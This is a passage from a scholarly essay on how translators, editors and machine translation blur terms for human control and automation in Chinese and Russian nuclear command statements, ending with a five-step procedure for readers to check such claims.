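| "affirmed the need" | *renwei … ying* (认为……应), held that they should | Whether either state has promised anything |
| "to maintain" | *weichi* (维持), to maintain or uphold | What the present practice is |
| "human control" | *you renlei kongzhi* (由人类控制), control by humans | Which people, how many, and whether they must approve an action or may only stop it |
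| "over the decision" | *de jueding* (的决定), the decision | Whether someone may decide in advance and leave a machine to act later |
| "to use nuclear weapons" | *he wuqi shiyong* (核武器使用), nuclear weapons use | How far machines may shape the warning before the decision or carry the order after it |

The Chinese wording is ambiguous where the English isn't, because the particle *de* can attach to a short phrase or a long one. It can mean that humans should keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", or that the leaders should uphold an existing decision "that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". The second would be the wider commitment, since use includes sending the order and launching the missile, but Xinhua almost certainly meant the first. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same English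 words as the American readout, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it.

The accounts also place the nuclear clause differently. In Xinhua's Chinese, it ends a long sentence about AI governance, after the promotion of AI for good. The ministry's translators gave it a separate sentence. The White House followed it with a call for care and responsibility in developing military AI, which is missing from both of those Chinese accounts. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added that call a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). An analyst who compared only the two main readouts would therefore wrongly conclude that Beijing had refused to mention military AI.

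None of these versions of the nuclear clause contains the words "artificial intelligence". Journalists and editors added them. Xinhua's English brief *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) has "human control, instead of AI", and the German broadcaster DW reported that humans and not AI should make the decision. The addition fits the occasion, and Biden's national security adviser also presented the statement as a step on AI risk, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). But the addition narrows the clause's meaning, because a simple timer that fired missiles if nobody answered would violate "human control", yet many people wouldn't call it AI.

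Other sources have broadened the sentence. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published by the Arms Control Association, states in a photo caption that the two presidents agreed AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. Execution covers the last two steps of the chain, which neither government mentioned. Richter and Tom put "human-in-the-loop" in quotation marks and cite the Chinese ministry, although the phrase appears in neither of the ministry's English accounts. As Scharre and Horowitz use the phrase, it would exclude a system in which a leader can only cancel a launch, but "human control" might not.

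### "Relevant weapon systems"

China's own documents on military AI use different wording. In its Chinese-language submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, the Chinese government states its aim as *quebao you ren kongzhi xiangguan wuqi xitong* (确保由人控制相关武器系统), to ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems. The submission does not list the relevant systems. China used nearly the same words in 2021, adding that people must be able to suspend such systems at any time.

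A government white paper on arms control repeated the formula in November 2025. Saalman sees this as a return to broader language after the explicit mention of nuclear weapons in Lima, and as a sign that China's position may change. That is possible, but the Lima formula covers a decision about one kind of weapon, while the older one covers the operation of an unnamed set of weapons, so a government could hold both positions at once. The white paper would be stronger evidence of a retreat if the passage Saalman quotes were about nuclear decisions and left out the Lima sentence, but it is about military AI in general.

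She also notices a new term, "human primacy", in the official English version of the white paper. It probably translates *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), which literally means "taking people as the root" and heads the corresponding paragraph of the UN submission. Chinese officials have applied the slogan to economic and social policy for decades, and translators usually write "people-centered" in that context. "Primacy" suggests that a person ranks above the machine and can overrule it, which the slogan doesn't specify.

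## Glossaries, government translators and machine translation

Translators working for the Chinese government produced the phrase "human primacy," and they could at least ask the authors what they meant. Most Russian and Chinese statements about nuclear command reach English readers through several people who never speak to one another, and any of them can lose a distinction the author made.

### Where distinctions disappear

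Suppose an officer in Norland writes, in Russian, that the country's *avtomatizirovannaya sistema boevogo upravleniya* (automated combat control system) passes orders to the launchers *v avtomaticheskom rezhime* (in automatic mode). Under the Soviet definitions, "automated" and "automatic" do not conflict here. A specialist would understand that the system has a staff but that none of them handles an order on its way to the launchers.

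| Who handles the sentence | English version | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| A translator who knows the terms | "The automated combat control system passes orders to the launchers in automatic mode" | Nothing |
| A translator who does not | "The automated battle control system transmits commands to the launchers in automated mode" | Two adjectives have become one |
| An editor | "Automated battle system sends launch commands" | The mode has gone, and commands to launchers have become commands to launch |
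| A reporter who has read only the headline | "Norland has a system that can issue launch commands by itself" | The machine now originates the order |

The second translator has no military dictionary, and "automated" seems a safe translation of both Russian words. The editor wants a one-line headline. The reporter doesn't read Russian and mistakes the headline for the officer's own statement.

The translator understates the machine's role, because "automated mode" no longer shows that the order travels without human help. The editor and the reporter then exaggerate that role. Anyone who later cites both the headline and the report will seem to have two sources for a claim the officer never made. Similarly, a magazine turned Bruce Blair's account of Perimeter into an admission by Moscow.

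A translation program can make the translator's mistake too, because it learns from texts people have already translated and tends to choose the English word that most often accompanied the Russian one. If past translators wrote "automated" for both adjectives, the program will probably do the same.

### American government translators

Much of the Soviet and Chinese news that American scholars quoted came from the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service. The public gained access to its translations in 1974, according to Aftergood (2014). By the late 1980s the service was publishing a Daily Report every weekday in eight regional volumes, including one each for China and the Soviet Union. Subscribers paid for the volumes, but anyone could read them at many federal depository libraries.

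The service printed a notice explaining that its staff wrote the headlines and anything in brackets, and put a question mark before words they had guessed from the context. Users who cited a translation had to identify the service as a secondary source. A historian who quotes one of these translations as a Soviet marshal's own words, without naming the service, doesn't tell readers that the quotation comes from a secondary source.

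That notice appears in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Glossary of Arms Control Terms* (1988), a 79-page list for people working with Russian texts. The compilers extracted it from their Soviet Military Terminology Project, a computerized dictionary with 22,000 entries, and included terms from the intermediate-range missile treaty that Washington and Moscow had signed in December 1987. Several entries show what a specialist adds to a literal translation.

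| Russian entry | Word for word | English in the 1988 glossary |
|---|---|---|
| *Sistema puska, avtomaticheskaya* | Automatic launch system | Automatic launch sequencer |
| *Upravlenie i svyaz'* | Control and communications | Command, control and communications |
| *Sistema upravleniya* | Control system | Guidance and control system (of a rocket or missile) |
| *Sistema obespecheniya bezopasnosti* | System for ensuring safety or security | Security system, with a note that the Russian means "safety system" |
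| *Sderzhivanie* | Holding back | Deterrence |
| *Ustrashenie* | Frightening | Intimidation; deterrence |

"Automatic launch system" sounds like a machine that decides when to fire. The compilers accurately translated *avtomaticheskaya* as "automatic", but avoided that impression by using the noun "sequencer". A sequencer runs through the steps of a launch in order after somebody has started it.

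The entry for *sistema upravleniya* is right for a missile but wrong for a headquarters. A translator who relied on it for an article about command posts would write "guidance system" where the article means a command system. *Sderzhivanie* and *ustrashenie* can both be translated as "deterrence", which hides the difference between them. The compilers partly noticed this, since they list "strategy of intimidation" first for the phrase with *ustrashenie* and mark "strategy of deterrence" as a rare translation.

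The glossary has no entry for *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated). It lists first, disarming, preemptive and massed strikes, but not the *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar* (retaliatory-meeting strike). The missing terms may have been in the larger dictionary. Arms control treaties of the time counted missiles and launchers, so the compilers had little reason to include command systems. Still, a translator with only this glossary would have found the word for "automatic" but had to guess at *avtomatizirovannyi*.

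Abbreviations were a problem long before that. The Department of the Army's *Glossary of Soviet Military and Related Abbreviations* (1957) warns that one abbreviation may stand for "a confusing number of totally different words", so that often only context settles the meaning. *AK*, for example, could be a motor column, an artillery corps, an automatic gyropilot or ascorbic acid. The prefix *avto-* meant "automatic" in some entries and "motor vehicle" in others. *Upravlenie* often meant an office, as in the Army Automobile Directorate, which a literal reader might take to mean automobile control. A translator therefore shouldn't assume that an unfamiliar Russian abbreviation beginning with A has anything to do with automation.

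### The end of public access

In 1995 the government replaced the printed Daily Reports with an online subscription service, World News Connection. The CIA reorganized its translation office as the Open Source Center in 2004 and kept supplying the service for another nine years. In October 2013 the Federation of American Scientists (2013) reported that the CIA had decided to stop. Public access ended on 31 December 2013.

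Users protested. The National Coalition for History coordinated a letter of 18 December that asked the government instead to publish all unclassified, copyright-free translations, according to Secrecy News' *Orgs Ask DNI to Preserve Access to World News Connection* (2013). A few months later, a former subscriber complained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Missing the Open Source Center / World News Connection* (2014) that the service would have helped readers follow the many crises of early 2014, when Russia seized Crimea.

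Two commercial services cover part of the gap. East View sells an archive of 856,013 World News Connection items from 1995 to 2013, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *World News Connection* (2024). BBC Monitoring in Britain, a comparable subscription service, covers newer material and in 2013 carried many of the same translations.

Neither is a free, official source of current translations, so English readers now depend a good deal on researchers, volunteers and advocacy groups, such as the blog that summarized Timoshenko's article on Perimeter or the think tank CSIS, which published a Chinese textbook chapter in both languages. The Academy of Military Science published its sentence on launching before impact in 2013, the last year of public access. Many English readers learned of it from Gregory Kulacki, who translated it for an advocacy group and was making his own argument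 about Chinese policy. He quoted the passage at length, so others could check his work. But the obvious source for a second translation, by somebody with no stake in the argument, was no longer available to them.

### Glossaries agreed across borders

In 2006, after almost twenty years of discussing nuclear arms control, American and Chinese scientists decided that good interpreters were not enough, because the two sides were giving different meanings to the same term. In 2008, the National Academy of Sciences and a Chinese disarmament association published the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* to address the problem.

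The scientists sorted about a thousand terms by difficulty. Most needed only a matching term in the other language. Some had one meaning but several possible equivalents in the other language, so the scientists wrote a common definition and printed it in both. Other terms meant different things to different groups, such as soldiers and diplomats, even within one language. For these, the scientists listed the competing meanings. "Automated" needs the same treatment, since no single definition would cover both ISO/IEC's sense and the everyday one. In the preface, however, the scientists justified the work by citing proliferation, nuclear terrorism, nuclear power and inspections, and did not mention command systems, early warning or AI.

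Such a work can quickly become outdated. Its Chinese title translates "nuclear security" as *he anquan* (核安全), but in the 2022 glossary of the five nuclear-weapon states, *he anquan* is "nuclear safety", meaning the prevention of accidents, and "nuclear security" is *he anbao* (核安保). A translator who consulted only one of the two works could misread a Chinese official who mentions *he anquan*.

The National Academies credit the scientists' glossary with leading to the governments' glossary. China coordinated the work, and the five states published a first edition in 2015. The second, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), has entries in English, Chinese, French and Russian. Its seven chapters cover arms control, testing, nuclear material, non-proliferation, energy, safety and security, and verification. No chapter is on command and control or AI. Launch on warning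 would belong under "strategic policy", but that part has only three terms: de-targeting, declaratory policy and positive security assurances. It takes up about two pages, compared with fourteen for the part on international safeguards.

The glossary's language versions differ, even though experts from all five governments worked by consensus. The foreword refers to 60 *new* terms in English, French and Russian, but to *gong 60 ge citiao* (共60个词条), 60 entries in all, in Chinese. The versions agree only if the book contains nothing but new terms. The English version defines declaratory policy as "policy related to nuclear forces" that a state announces publicly, while the Russian version has *politika, svyazannaya s ispol'zovaniem yadernykh sil*, policy connected with the *use* of nuclear forces. A public promise about the size of an arsenal would fit the English definition better than the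 Russian one.

Oleg Shakirov proposed in his 2023 paper for the European Leadership Network that the five states add a section to their glossary on AI, or more broadly on the security of command and control. He thought the lack of a common language was complicating discussion inside countries as well as between them. His own survey illustrates this for Russia, where the officers and the international relations scholars who write about AI overlap only occasionally, and a single Russian entry would have to satisfy both groups.

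It would also take time. The five states took about four years to produce the first edition, starting in 2011, and nearly three to produce the second, from the decision of January 2019 to the end of 2021. The glossary has no legal force, and it says that its terms may have other meanings in other contexts. A government that benefits from vagueness about "human control" could refuse to define it. I still think the proposal is worth pursuing, because even a failed negotiation over "automated" would show which governments use the word for a system with people in it.

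Even a single new term, such as "failsafe", can be hard to translate. American experts use "nuclear failsafe" for measures against mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Chinese Translations of Nuclear Failsafe* (2025) discusses whether Chinese should translate the term's meaning or imitate its sound. Some Japanese experts favored writing out the English sound, which tells readers only that the term is foreign. The Russian version is *bezotkaznaya sistema bezopasnosti*, roughly "a safety system that does not fail". In engineering, a fail-safe device ends in a safe state *after* it fails, so the Russian implies a stronger guarantee than the English. The Russian version also contains *bezopasnost'*, the noun for both safety and security that needed a note in 1988.

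### Translation programs

Researchers do not appear to have published a test of how well translation programs or language models distinguish *avtomatizirovannyi* from *avtomaticheskii*, or how they translate *zhinenghua* and *yujing fanji*. A high score on a general test would not show that a program translates these terms correctly, because testers usually compare its output with a human translation and average the results over many sentences. Writing "automated" instead of "automatic" in a 25-word sentence leaves the other 24 words correct. If the human translator made the same substitution, a program that translates the word correctly is marked down.

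An easy and useful test of a translation program would be to write a hundred pairs of Russian sentences, identical except for the adjective, and count how often both members of a pair come out the same in English. Repeating the test with whole paragraphs would show whether context helps the program choose. A reader who knows no Russian can do this on a small scale by translating a sentence twice, swapping in the other adjective the second time. If the English doesn't change, the program's choice of "automated" is no evidence of what the author wrote.

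### A procedure for readers

A reader who meets an English claim about Russian or Chinese nuclear command can check it in five steps:

1. Find the original word.
2. Find which step it describes: detection, assessment, decision, transmission or launch.
3. Check how dictionaries and standards defined the word when the author wrote.
4. Separate plans and recommendations from equipment in service.
5. Translate the English claim back and compare it with the original.

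The last step, translating back into Russian, catches some errors and misses others. If an author wrote *avtomaticheskii* and the English has "automated", translating back will probably produce *avtomatizirovannyi*, and the mismatch is visible. If the author wrote *avtomatizirovannyi*, the same word comes back and no error shows, although an English reader may still have taken "automated" to mean a system without people.

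A 1962 article in a secret Soviet military journal was titled "Automation of Troop Control Processes Must be Comprehensive". The title appears in a note to the CIA's translation of a later article, Pospelov, Zubkov and Barishpolets (1978), in *The Use of Mathematical Network Planning Methods in Military Affairs*. A careless writer might cite the 1962 title as proof that Soviet officers wanted machines to control the army.

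The note gives only the English, so the Russian has to be reconstructed, probably as *Avtomatizatsiya protsessov upravleniya voiskami dolzhna byt' kompleksnoi*. "Troop control" would then be *upravlenie voiskami*, the commanding of troops. A Colonel N. Zubkov contributed to both articles, and the later one, from 1967, lists what such control involves: collecting and presenting information, making calculations, reaching a decision, planning and assigning tasks. That covers assessment, decision and transmission. The 1967 article proposes speeding up this work by charting which tasks had to wait for others. Officers at an artillery academy had used such a chart to show that 21 men could prepare a missile system that had needed 29.

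The Soviet military dictionary of 1965, close enough in date to help with the meaning, describes computers in troop control as equipment that makes the work of commands and staffs more effective. "Must be" marks a recommendation, so the title is not evidence of a system in service. The careless writer's claim translates back into Russian as *avtomaticheskoe upravlenie voiskami* (automatic control of troops), which is probably not what the title said. The 1962 title can fairly be paraphrased as a call to computerize all of a staff's work, not just isolated parts of it. Anyone who cites the title should add that its Russian wording is a guess.

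The Chinese example is the 2022 glossary's definition of "de-target" as not aiming missile systems at any country's territory in peacetime (*zai heping shiqi bu jiang daodan xitong miaozhun renhe guojia lingtu*, 在和平时期不将导弹系统瞄准任何国家领土). The term could appear in a headline such as "China agrees to de-target its nuclear missiles".

The original term is *bu miaozhun* (不瞄准), "not aiming". The English "de-" suggests that somebody has removed existing targets, but the Chinese does not. Aiming is part of preparing for launch. The definition does not cover how quickly a crew could aim the missiles again or who would order it, and Russia promised quick retargeting when it announced new command equipment in 2013. The date matters less here because the headline and the definition are both recent, but in an older text the same words might refer to a promise between two particular countries.

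The headline fails at the fourth step because the sentence defines a measure without stating that any country has adopted it, and the glossary's foreword rules out treating the definitions as commitments. Translating the headline back into Chinese produces *tongyi* (同意), "agrees", a verb that the definition doesn't contain.
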